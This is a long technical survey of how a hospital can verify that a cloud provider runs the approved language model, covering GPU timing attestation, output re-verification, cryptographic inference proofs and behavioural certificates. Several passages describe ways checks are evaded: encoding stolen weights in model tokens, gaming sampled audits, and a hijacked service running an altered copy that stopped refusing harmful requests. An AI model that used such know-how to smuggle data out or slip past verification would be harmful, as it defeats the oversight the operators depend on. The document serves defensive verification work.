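### Recognising GPUs without vendor keys

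All these methods start from a chip maker's signature, which many rented GPUs cannot provide. Alpay and Alpay (2026) try to recognise a GPU by its timing instead, in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. Each of a GPU's many small processing units takes a slightly different time to reach each part of the memory. A customer's program can measure these delays without special access. It then hashes a summary of the results, together with its own code and settings, into a certificate that others can check without a GPU.

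The pattern has to stay the same on one GPU and differ between GPUs. Alpay and Alpay ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and took 358 measurements. The typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles, and every map of delays correlated almost perfectly with the first. They also distinguished the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100 percent accuracy. But these are different products, with 170 and 188 processing units, so the result doesn't show that the method can separate two GPUs of the same model. Alpay and Alpay cite earlier research for that. Their own tests don't show whether the method would detect a company secretly moving the hospital's work to another GPU of the same model.

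The method seems more useful for catching a cheaper GPU sold as an expensive one. On a B200, the processing units split into two groups of 74, and reading across groups took 30 extra cycles, or 15.5 nanoseconds. An H200 showed two groups of 66, while an older V100 showed no split. A provider could change the GPU name that the software displays, but would find it harder to reproduce this structure.

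Alpay and Alpay combine the timing pattern with a location check. Like the ping test that Vahldiek-Oberwagner and Melara suggest, the check uses the speed of light in optical fibre to limit how far away a server can be. A round trip of 0.79 milliseconds gives a maximum distance of 79 kilometres. The host can delay its replies to seem farther away, but it cannot make them arrive sooner than light would. Measurements from 168 places put a B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 alternative sites. A similar test of a server in Sofia, using only 30 places, could not rule out Reykjavik.

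No protected hardware signs the timing measurements, so a dishonest host might return recorded or invented ones. Alpay and Alpay present the method for cooperative hosts and say that vendor attestation is stronger where it exists. The timings also do not show whether the GPU's firmware is intact. TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, and placing a server within 44 kilometres of the right data centre does not show that it is inside, where physical access is restricted.

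## Checking outputs to see which model produced them

A server whose GPUs have no vendor keys can't give the hospital signed evidence about them, but its answers still depend on the model's weights. The hospital, or an auditor working for it, can check whether the approved model would have produced those answers. This method, called output verification, needs little or no trusted hardware on the serving machine. It can also expose substitutions that a lax attestation policy allows, such as a model the company quantises while loading.

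Output verification doesn't show what else the server does. A server that runs the approved model and also copies every record to a third party will still return the right summaries.

### Running the request again

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the serving program picks a token at random, favoring higher scores. The program generates its random numbers from a seed, so a verifier with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed should get the same text.

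The same model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even with random choice switched off, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01. The order depends on the type of GPU, its software and how many other requests it is handling. A rounding difference can change one token, and the rest of the text can then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off and produced 80 different texts.

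The verifier can stop such differences from spreading by feeding the prompt and the provider's answer through the model together. One pass gives the logits at every position, based on the tokens the provider returned. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens then match.

Their main method, Token-DiFR, measures how serious the remaining mismatches are. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total:

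total = logit + temperature × noise

The seed fixes the noise, and the temperature is a setting that controls how much the noise counts. The score for each position is

verifier's highest total − verifier's total for the provider's token.

Suppose the verifier's highest totals are 12.31 for "mild" and 12.29 for "slight". If the provider returned "slight", the score is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If it returned "severe", with a total of 9.30, the score is 3.01, which suggests a different model or different settings. The verifier caps extreme scores, then averages all the scores over many tokens.

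To set a threshold, the verifier runs the approved model on trusted machines and finds an average that honest batches rarely exceed. The threshold depends on which machines count as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with a different serving library, the rounding differences were as large as those from storing the model's cache of earlier tokens in 8 bits. They left that library out of their main analysis because including it would have hidden the use of an 8-bit cache.

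The table shows their results for that model. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), restricted to thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1 percent of honest batches. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Change by the provider | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
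| 8-bit cache | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The method missed the temperature change completely when the honest batches came from two types of GPU. When the verifier and provider used the same type of GPU and the same software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

If its summaries are about 256 tokens long, the hospital would need four of them to detect 4-bit weights reliably and about forty to detect an 8-bit cache. A single bad summary may not noticeably change an average over forty, so Token-DiFR is better at detecting a lasting change than at verifying any particular summary.

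### Comparing internal values

The provider can make short answers easier to check by also sending a fingerprint of the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In Activation-DiFR, the provider and the verifier each use a shared random matrix to compress the activations into a few numbers, and the verifier measures the distance between the two results. On the same model, this method detected 4-bit weights with a restricted AUC of 0.99 using two tokens, and an 8-bit cache with a restricted AUC of nearly 1.00 using sixteen.

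An earlier method, TOPLOC, sends the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer. Karvonen and colleagues compared TOPLOC with Activation-DiFR at detecting an 8-bit cache. When the provider and verifier had different GPUs, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, and TOPLOC needed 32. When the GPUs matched, both needed less than one byte per token.

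Fingerprints show only that the approved model could have processed the text. A provider could write a summary with a cheap model, run the approved model over it once, and send a matching fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to cheat because the provider still has to run the approved model. But they report that reading text in one pass is often three to five times faster than generating it token by token, so a provider with a very cheap substitute might still save money. Token-DiFR would detect this because the cheap model's tokens would often differ from those the approved model would generate with the same seed.

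Both methods need the weights, so outsiders can use them only on models whose weights are public. Token-DiFR also needs the provider's seed and sampling procedure, unless the temperature is zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely token. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used temperature zero to audit five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were close to the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could pass such an audit by running the approved model only when the temperature is zero. Neither method has experimental results for speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

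### A trusted verification server

If the weights are secret, someone the company trusts has to do the recomputation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, designed to limit a different threat, weight theft. A thief who controls a model server could smuggle out the weights by choosing tokens that encode them in ordinary answers. In this system, a gateway logs every request, answer and seed, and an isolated verification server reruns a random sample.

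Rinberg and colleagues state five assumptions for a company defending itself against an intruder. The hospital has to read them as if the company itself might be cheating.

| Assumption | How a dishonest company could break it |
|---|---|
| The verification server runs its code correctly | It changes the code to approve its own substitutions |
| The log records every message correctly and nobody alters it | It logs the approved model's answers but sends others |
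| Nobody can predict or influence which messages the server checks | It uses the approved model only for those messages |
| The verification server is not itself a way to steal the weights | This mainly protects the company |
| Nobody can choose or bias the random numbers | It tries seeds until it gets the answer it wants |

Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the verification server in a TEE. The hospital would then need to attest a few verification servers instead of relying on evidence from all 5,000 model servers. The log is harder to handle, because the hospital approved a program that doesn't store patients' records. The hospital could keep the log itself, since it already has its requests and the answers, and send a random sample to the verification server. The company would have to commit to each seed when it answers, so that it can't search later for one that fits the answer.

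In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the text's capacity to carry hidden data. Stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-positive rate as 10⁻² (1 percent) in its abstract but as 10⁻² percent (0.01 percent) in its list of contributions. If the rate applies to each token, about 92 percent of honest 256-token summaries would contain at least one flagged token at the higher rate, compared with 2.5 percent at the lower one. Anyone who wants to act on single flagged tokens needs to know which rate is correct.

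Checking takes less computation than serving because the verifier reads the answer in one pass, but the hospital would save little. Suppose generating a token takes four times as much work as reading one. For an 8,000-token record and a 256-token summary, serving takes 8,000 + 4 × 256 = 9,024 units of work and checking takes 8,256, or 91 percent as much. Rechecking 1 percent of requests would therefore add about 0.9 percent to the total work.

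### Checking parts of the computation

A verifier can also check small parts of the computation instead of repeating all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider records a trace, which is all the activations from one request, and commits to it with a Merkle tree. After that, the provider can't change a value without changing the root hash.

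The verifier then picks a random neuron in the output layer. The provider reveals that neuron's activation, the activations that feed into it, and the connecting weights, and the verifier recomputes the neuron. The verifier then picks one of the neurons that feed into it at random, checks that one in the same way, and continues back to the input. This path always includes the later layers and ties the output to the real input. An earlier idea, checking unconnected neurons at random, worked poorly because the differences between models appeared mostly in the later layers.

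In a simple network with 32 fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons, checking one path covers 32 of the 131,072 neurons and uses 131,072 of the 537 million weights. Anchuri and colleagues report that checking paths instead of producing full cryptographic proofs cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. If one path has a 10 percent chance of hitting an error, the chance that at least one of 44 paths hits it is 1 − 0.9⁴⁴, or about 99 percent.

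In experiments on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the test always detected a model that behaved very differently, and several attempts to forge a trace failed. But the security argument covers only models whose outputs differ substantially from the approved model's, which may exclude a good 4-bit version of it. Each check also reveals some weights and activations, so a company with a secret model would leak a little more of it every time.

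*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that keeps the weights hidden by running the checks in a TEE on the provider's premises. AFTUNE divides a model into blocks of consecutive layers. The provider runs the model at full speed on ordinary GPUs, saves the values that pass between blocks, and sends the client hashes of those values. Later the client picks a block, and an attested program in a CPU's TEE reruns it and compares the result with the saved values, allowing for rounding. The TEE needs to hold only one block at a time.

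AFTUNE also covers fine-tuning, in which a provider trains an existing model further on a customer's data. For fine-tuning, it divides the work by training steps as well as by layers. Suppose the hospital pays for 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on a 32-layer model, and each block covers four layers and three steps. That makes 8 × 1,000 = 8,000 blocks. If the company faked 1 percent of them, checking 300 at random would catch it about 95 percent of the time. If it faked only one block, it would escape detection 96 percent of the time. The hospital must keep its choice of blocks secret until the company has committed to the hashes. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model's computation layer by layer, describes the same danger, that a provider that knows which layers will be checked can tamper with the others.

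The TEE can also check a GPU's work while it serves a request. To check that two n × n matrices A and B multiply to give C, it can pick a random vector r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr.

Using a random vector to check a claimed product C of two n × n matrices takes about 3n² multiplications, instead of the n³ needed to recompute C. When n is 4,000, that is 48 million instead of 64 billion. With exact arithmetic and a vector of random zeros and ones, a wrong C passes at most half the time, so it would pass checks with twenty such vectors less than once in a million times. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of check to the floating-point arithmetic of attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. With 6,000-token prompts, its system produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as an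 earlier method of the same type. The system protects only against tampering, so the GPU's operator could still read the records.

### Two servers and a referee

In refereed delegation, two servers run the same request and a referee settles any disagreement. Anchuri and colleagues include a version for neural networks. If the answers differ, the referee compares the servers' commitments halfway through the computation. If the commitments match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the range until one step is left, then computes that step itself. Narrowing a billion steps to one takes 30 rounds, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion.

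The referee does very little work, but somebody has to pay for a second full run, and the model's owner has to give the weights to a second operator. The method also assumes that at least one server is honest. If both use the same cheaper model, their answers agree and the referee never gets involved. Rounding can also make two honest servers disagree. Karvonen and colleagues point to software that always adds numbers in the same order, which gives identical results as long as the hardware and serving program are also the same.

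### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a client check an answer without needing the weights, a second server or trusted hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, turns the model's computation into a system of equations, and proves that the answer satisfies them. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything else about the weights.

Such proofs used to be impractical. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that an older system, zkLLM, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, but newer systems prove a whole sequence at once. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved all 4,096 tokens of a sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Solberg also gives figures for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

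| System | Model | What it proved | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens | 32 CPU threads | 104 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 32 CPU threads | 526 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | One GPU | 92.5 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | One GPU | 398 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion parameters) | 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | One GPU | About 220 seconds |
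| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 153 sampled checks | One GPU | 450 seconds |

The DeepProve times come from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), and the FlashProve time follows from its speed of about 111 tokens per second.

Generating Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. If the hospital sent 100,000 requests of that length a day, proving all of them would cost $6,400 a day, and proving 1 percent would cost $64. Each proof is about 135 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The chance of a false proof passing is about 1 in 10³¹.

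Sable proves the computation of an integer version of the model, because equations of this kind need exact arithmetic. The company would have to serve that version, which isn't quite the same as the original. On a standard set of texts, the two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3 percent of positions. Many of the mismatches may be harmless, since integer versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The hospital should still evaluate and approve the integer version separately.

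Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, which would take 20 days at 1,000 proofs a day. FlashProve hides the weights and has smaller proofs, about 18.8 MB per request. But by default it checks only one token, the most likely one after a window of text, and it doesn't check random sampling. Sable checks every token, the sampling and where the answer stops.

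*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the model in its normal floating-point form and proves only random samples of the computation. It must take enough samples to stop a provider from retrying until they all miss the bad computation. If half the computation is bad, 105 samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would succeed with probability at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. Song uses three pools of 105 samples, or 315 in total. To catch a provider when only a tenth of the computation is bad, the system needs 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

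At the default setting, a provider can therefore get just under half the computation wrong in every response and still pass. For example, it could take 49 percent of the tokens from another model. Song chose this setting because common ways of cheating, such as switching to a smaller model or quantising all the large matrix multiplications, affect more than half the computation. A provider might also pass if it blanked out the earlier part of the prompt above a certain layer. Song estimates that this could save about 70 percent of the work of reading the prompt, while the checks might count only 4 percent of the computation as bad, but considers the trick too exotic to defend against. The proof that the newest version hides the weights is unfinished.

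A valid proof shows that the provider used the weights it committed to, whatever those weights are. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a provider could advertise a large model but fill it with weights that make most of its layers do nothing useful. The provider then runs a small model inside it, and every proof is valid. The attack works only if nobody has tied the commitment to a known model, so the hospital needs to confirm that the commitment matches the weights it approved. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that when a model calls outside tools, proofs of the model's own computation don't prevent the provider from inventing a tool's result.

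### Testing the service from outside

If the company reveals only its answers, the hospital can still test them statistically. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the distribution of one-token answers from the company's service with that of a trusted copy of the model, such as the developer's own service. An audit uses at most a few hundred output tokens.

A simple calculation shows why that can be enough. Suppose the approved model answers "yes" to a question 50 percent of the time, and the substitute does so 40 percent of the time. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate needs about 260 answers to detect the difference 90 percent of the time. Halving the difference quadruples the number of answers needed, so if the substitute says "yes" 49 percent of the time, the test needs about 26,000. It needs the same number if the company uses the 40 percent substitute for only a tenth of requests,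 because the overall rate is then also 49 percent.

Quantised models behave much like the originals, so they are hard to detect from their outputs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a test by Zhu and others that ranks each answer against about 100 answers from a local copy of the model. The test could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from unquantised ones.

A cheating company can also recognise a test. *One Token Is Enough* distinguishes providers that ignore the traffic, those that detect known test questions and send them to the real model, and those that try to imitate the real model's distribution of answers. The hospital can make its tests harder to detect by writing new questions that look like ordinary records, but it can't rule out imitation.

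The methods compare as follows.

| Method | What the provider must reveal | Main cost | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Seed and sampling method; weights to the verifier | One pass per checked request | Small changes in short samples |
| Activation fingerprints | Compressed activations; weights to the verifier | The same pass, plus data for each token | Text that another model wrote |
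| Random paths through a trace | Some weights and activations | Milliseconds of proving | Models that behave alike |
| Rerunning blocks in a TEE | Hashes to the client; weights inside the TEE | Storing values and rerunning blocks | A few bad blocks |
| Two servers | Weights to a second operator | A second full run | Collusion |
| Full proof with Sable | In practice, the weights | 41 to 50 times the computation | A commitment to the wrong weights |
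| Black-box test | Nothing beyond its answers | Hundreds to thousands of questions | Quantised models and rare substitutions |

If the hospital's model has public weights, Token-DiFR is probably the best place to start, because it takes little compute and any auditor can run it. If the weights are secret, a verification server in a TEE is more practical today than proving every answer.

### How many checks are enough

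Suppose the company gives the hospital b bad responses, a verifier checks a random share r of all responses, and each check recognises a bad response with probability s. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − r × s)ᵇ.

If the verifier checks 1 percent of responses with 90 percent sensitivity, it has a 0.9 percent chance of catching any particular bad response. With 500 bad responses, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.991⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent.

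| Bad responses | Chance of catching one, checking 1 percent | Chance of catching one, checking 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 61% |
| 100 | 59% | 99.99% |
| 500 | 98.9% | Almost 100% |

The total number of responses doesn't affect these chances, but it affects the number of false alarms. If there are a million responses a day, the verifier checks 10,000 of them. About five of the 500 bad responses will be in that sample, and the verifier will recognise four or five of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of honest responses, it will raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 4 percent of its alarms will be real. The auditor can then rerun the flagged requests with a more sensitive method, such as activation fingerprints if the provider saved them.

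A similar calculation applies to inspecting machines. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 instances, 100 of them are bad, and an inspector examines 300 at random with a test that never fails. The chance of missing all 100 is slightly less than 0.97¹⁰⁰, so the inspector finds at least one about 95 percent of the time. If only one instance is bad, the chance of finding it is 300 ÷ 10,000, or 3 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the inspector would have to examine 9,500.

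Checking responses every day can find a single bad instance sooner. If the load balancer spreads a million requests a day evenly, that instance gives 100 bad responses daily. Checking 1 percent of responses would have a 59 percent chance of catching at least one on the first day and a 93 percent chance within three days. To identify the instance, the hospital needs a record of which one answered each request, for example from the key it used to encrypt the request.

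All these figures assume that the checks are independent. A sensitivity of 90 percent could instead mean that the test always detects nine kinds of substitution and never the tenth. A company that used the tenth kind would escape detection however many responses the verifier checked, and the hospital would have to add a different kind of test to catch it.

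## Whether approved code behaves as certified

A matching measurement identifies the code and weights the hospital is relying on, but someone has to review and test them to find out how well they work. Even if all 5,000 servers pass attestation, their answers match the approved weights, and an organisation the hospital trusts guards the machines, the serving program could have a bug that lets an intruder read patients' records, and the model could leave an allergy out of a summary.

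### Break-ins at two attested services

NEAR AI serves open models inside TEEs. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in SGLang, the serving program, and could then run code on one model server. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as that server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded the account details of about 100 users and the chat histories of 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEEs.

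NEAR AI points out that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from vulnerabilities in the software inside the protected environment. The serving program has to read every record to summarise it, so anyone who takes over that program can read the records too.

According to Miller, the intruder needed two mistakes by NEAR AI. The company had left an administrative function of SGLang without a password, and a bug in its own proxy let an outside request reach that function. The settings were public, and teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July. It noted the missing password in August and, in September, that only the proxy protected the function. It missed that the function could run code and that the proxy had a bug, much as earlier reviewers had missed the flaw in Venice's encryption.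 Attestation could confirm that the servers used the settings teemoon was reading, but teemoon still had to recognise that they were dangerous.

A break-in of this kind can leave a server's evidence unchanged, and identical servers share the same bugs. If the hospital's whole fleet ran the vulnerable program, all 5,000 servers would pass attestation even though every one needed the repair.

The break-in at Phala, which also serves models only inside TEEs, had a different cause. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* relays Phala's statement that an attacker compromised a server on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November, and took application credentials from virtual machines. The server handled requests from OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to many providers. Miller reports that the server was running in a developer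 bypass mode and that the attacker also broke into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Phala's service fails the check for back doors and debugging paths on *Is private inference real yet?*, a website that rates such services, though the failure may reflect a different weakness.

Attestation could have caught the problem at Phala only if the measured configuration included the bypass mode. A verifier with a strict policy could then have rejected the server, as it should reject any virtual machine in debug mode. Otherwise, the server would have looked the same as a protected one.

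Decoy data can expose leaks that attestation misses. ENTER.CO reports that researchers at the security company Dragos sent two million test prompts through OpenRouter, each containing a unique tracking link or a decoy credential. Somebody later tried to use the decoys, and the researchers traced the decoys to at least three providers. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced that it had dropped three providers and had stopped listing 125 endpoints as keeping no data, some only as a precaution. It did not name the three providers, but ENTER.CO and Miller both list Phala among them.

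The hospital could do the same with invented patients whose records each contain a unique link. This would test what happens to a record after the model has summarised it, which output verification cannot show. But a thief might copy the records and never open the links, so a month without any link being opened is only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

### Running the tests inside a TEE

To find out whether the model's summaries are accurate, the hospital needs test results that it knows apply to the model on its servers. A behavioural certificate links results to a model through a signed statement that a specific model, set up in a specific way, got a certain score on a certain test.

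In *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) produce several kinds of such statements by running the tests inside a TEE. They call the method property attestation, after an older idea for proving what a computer's software does instead of only identifying it. Ordinary Python code in the TEE measures the model and the data, runs the test, and gets the result signed with the hardware's attestation key.

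| Signed once for each | What the statement ties together |
|---|---|
| Training set | The data and a property such as its ratio of women to men |
| Model | The model, its training data, and the training method and settings |
| Model | The model, a test set, and a score for accuracy, fairness or robustness |
| Answer | The model, an input and an output |

A client can join these statements into a chain showing, for example, that an answer came from model M, that M was trained on dataset D, and that M scored 94 percent on test set T. The client has to check that the same digest of M appears in every statement, or the company could combine one model's score with another model's answer.

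Duddu and colleagues tried this with a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 60,000 tiny images, using SGX, Intel's older type of TEE.

| Task | Starting up | Computing | Signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 36.5 seconds | 514 seconds | 5.4 milliseconds |
| Measuring its accuracy | 36.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 5.7 milliseconds |
| Classifying 100 pictures | 32 seconds | 70 milliseconds | 6.6 milliseconds |

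Signing adds almost no time to training or testing. But the results don't include timings for the same work outside the TEE, so they don't show how much the TEE itself slows it down. The experiment also ran on a CPU, with a classifier far smaller than a language model. GPUs can run at close to normal speed in confidential mode, so the method should carry over to larger models, but the experiment does not test this.

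The hospital could have an outside auditor evaluate its model in the same way. The auditor and the company first agree on an evaluation program and record its measurement. A confidential virtual machine starts the program and attests to both parties. The company then releases the key to its encrypted weights, and the auditor releases the key to its encrypted questions. The program hashes everything it loads, runs the questions, scores the answers and writes a result. It puts a hash of the result into the free field of the hardware's report, which the processor signs.

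The auditor never sees the weights, and the company never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to pass them. The signed result should contain

- the digests of the weights, tokenizer and configuration
- the digest of the test questions and of any model that graded the answers
- the measurement of the evaluation program
- the system prompt, tools, filters and sampling settings
- the number of tests and the number of failures
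- a nonce or a date

The program can also include a hash of all the answers. If somebody later disputes the score, the auditor can show that the answers it kept are the ones the program graded.

The signature shows that this program computed this score from these questions, but not that the questions were a good test. For example, an auditor who tested the model only on records of routine check-ups could issue a valid certificate that is no use to an intensive care unit.

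### What has to stay the same

The certificate applies only to the setup the auditor tested, so the hospital's verifier has to compare the digests in the certificate with those in each server's evidence.

The weights matter most. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) describes how an intruder replaced a model on the AI company's service for 53 hours with a public copy of the same model, altered to stop it refusing harmful requests. The intruder did not change the prompt template, the tokenizer or the serving configuration. When Prime Intellect tested the altered model, it scored as well as the original on two capability benchmarks but almost never refused harmful requests.

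| Test of refusals | Original model | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

An auditor's certificate of the original model's refusal rate would have been wrong for those 53 hours. Customers who judged the service by its ordinary answers would probably not have noticed. On an attested fleet, the weight digest would have stopped matching as soon as a server loaded and hashed the replacement.

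The system prompt, tools and filters can also change the model's behaviour. The system prompt is the set of instructions the company puts before every request. Tools are programs the model can call, such as a drug database, and filters block certain requests or answers.

| What has to stay fixed | A change that could matter | What the hospital can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy that no longer refuses harmful requests | Weight digest |
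| Precision | Rounding to 4 bits while loading | Weight digest and launch options |
| Tokenizer and prompt template | An outdated template | A digest of each file |
| System prompt | A new instruction to keep summaries under 50 words | A hash of the prompt |
| Tools | A drug database that is a year old | A hash of each tool and its data |
| Filters | A filter for dangerous doses, switched off | A digest of the filter and its settings |
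| Sampling settings | A higher temperature | Limits built into the measured program |

Tools are the hardest item to keep unchanged. If the drug database runs on another company's server, that company can change it without altering any hash in the hospital's fleet. The server would need its own attestation, or the certifier would have to treat the tool's answers as untrusted input.

Sampling settings pose another problem because many services let the customer choose them for each request. The auditor can test across the permitted range, or the serving program can reject any setting the auditor did not test.

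Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated AI agents from different organisations that send each other requests, and measured what happens when someone changes an agent's model, tools or system prompt. Before an agent runs, a checkpoint outside the model compares all three with approved values and refuses the request if any of them differ. The table shows how often the simulated attacks failed.

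| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Rewriting the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

Without the check, an attack failed only if the model refused. Swapping the model always worked because the replacement never refused. The check does not protect against instructions hidden in data that an agent reads, because such an attack leaves the approved model, tools and prompt in place.

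Nguyen and Husain ran everything in one process and used no signed hardware reports, so the experiment tests the comparison but not the evidence behind it. They also identify a tool by its module and function name. An altered function that kept both names might pass that check, so the hospital would need a hash of the tool's code.

### What an update does to a certificate

If the company changes any item in the certificate, such as by fine-tuning the model or shortening the system prompt, the auditor's results no longer describe the running system and the auditor has to repeat the tests. Repeating them mostly takes computing time. If each test takes 10 seconds, 10,000 tests take about 28 hours on one server, or 17 minutes on a hundred.

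Urgent repairs are more difficult. NEAR AI installed its repair for SGLang on all its model servers. If the hospital's company had to do the same, the hospital could insist on a full evaluation first, which would leave the vulnerable program running for longer, or accept the repair at once and rely on a certificate for a different program.

The hospital and the auditor can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand which tests each kind of change requires. A repair to the serving program doesn't change the weights, so the auditor could run a few hundred old questions through both versions and use output verification to confirm that the answers still match. New weights, a new number format or a new system prompt would need the full evaluation. Somebody also has to withdraw the old certificate when the update is finished.

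A certificate can also go out of date even when nothing in the fleet has changed. If doctors start prescribing a drug that appeared after the auditor wrote the questions, the score no longer reflects the records the model receives. An expiry date forces somebody to review the questions.

### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose the auditor runs 10,000 independent tests and the model passes all of them. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

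(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000.

The tests cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300,000 failures a day across a billion similar requests. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero.

| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 1 million requests | Failures a day at 1 billion requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 million |
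| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3 | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 1 |

The auditor would need three billion clean tests, equal to three days of the service's traffic, to lower the bound to one failure a day at a billion daily requests. A single failure among the 10,000 tests would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the auditor wrote 100 patient histories and reworded each one 100 times. If all the versions of a history pass or fail together, the 10,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 3 percent.

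It also assumes that the tests resemble real requests and that the auditor recognises every failure. Suppose the model fails whenever a record mentions a certain rare allergy, and one record in a million does. The chance that 10,000 random tests include such a record is about 1 percent, yet the model would fail about 1,000 times a day if it handled a billion requests daily. An attacker who discovered the weakness could trigger it at will, so the average failure rate would be a poor measure of the risk.

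Staff could continue testing after the model goes into service. If doctors checked 100 randomly chosen summaries a day for a year and found no failures, the 36,500 checks would lower the bound to about 0.8 in 10,000. These checks use real records, which removes the doubt about whether the tests are realistic. But an update to the model during the year would restart the count.

### Recording data before it leaves

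No practical number of tests can rule out rare failures, so some systems restrict or record what a model does while it runs. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* presents one such system, CORDE, for AI agents that run inside a TEE but need outside services. For example, the hospital's assistant might look up a drug interaction on the web, and the search could reveal part of a patient's record.

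CORDE requires a program to declare any user data before sending it out of the TEE. The software wraps everything that comes from a user's request in a special data type, which ordinary code cannot send out. To make a web search, the program submits the exact text, the recipient and the reason to a ledger in a separate TEE. The program may send that text to that recipient once, and only after the ledger confirms that it has recorded the entry.

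Users can retrieve the entries later. The ledger signs the number of the latest entry, so if that number is 40, users can tell whether any of entries 1 to 40 are missing. A provider might also run two ledgers, declaring data to one and showing users the other. To prevent this, users check that the inference service and the entries they retrieve give the same public key for the ledger.

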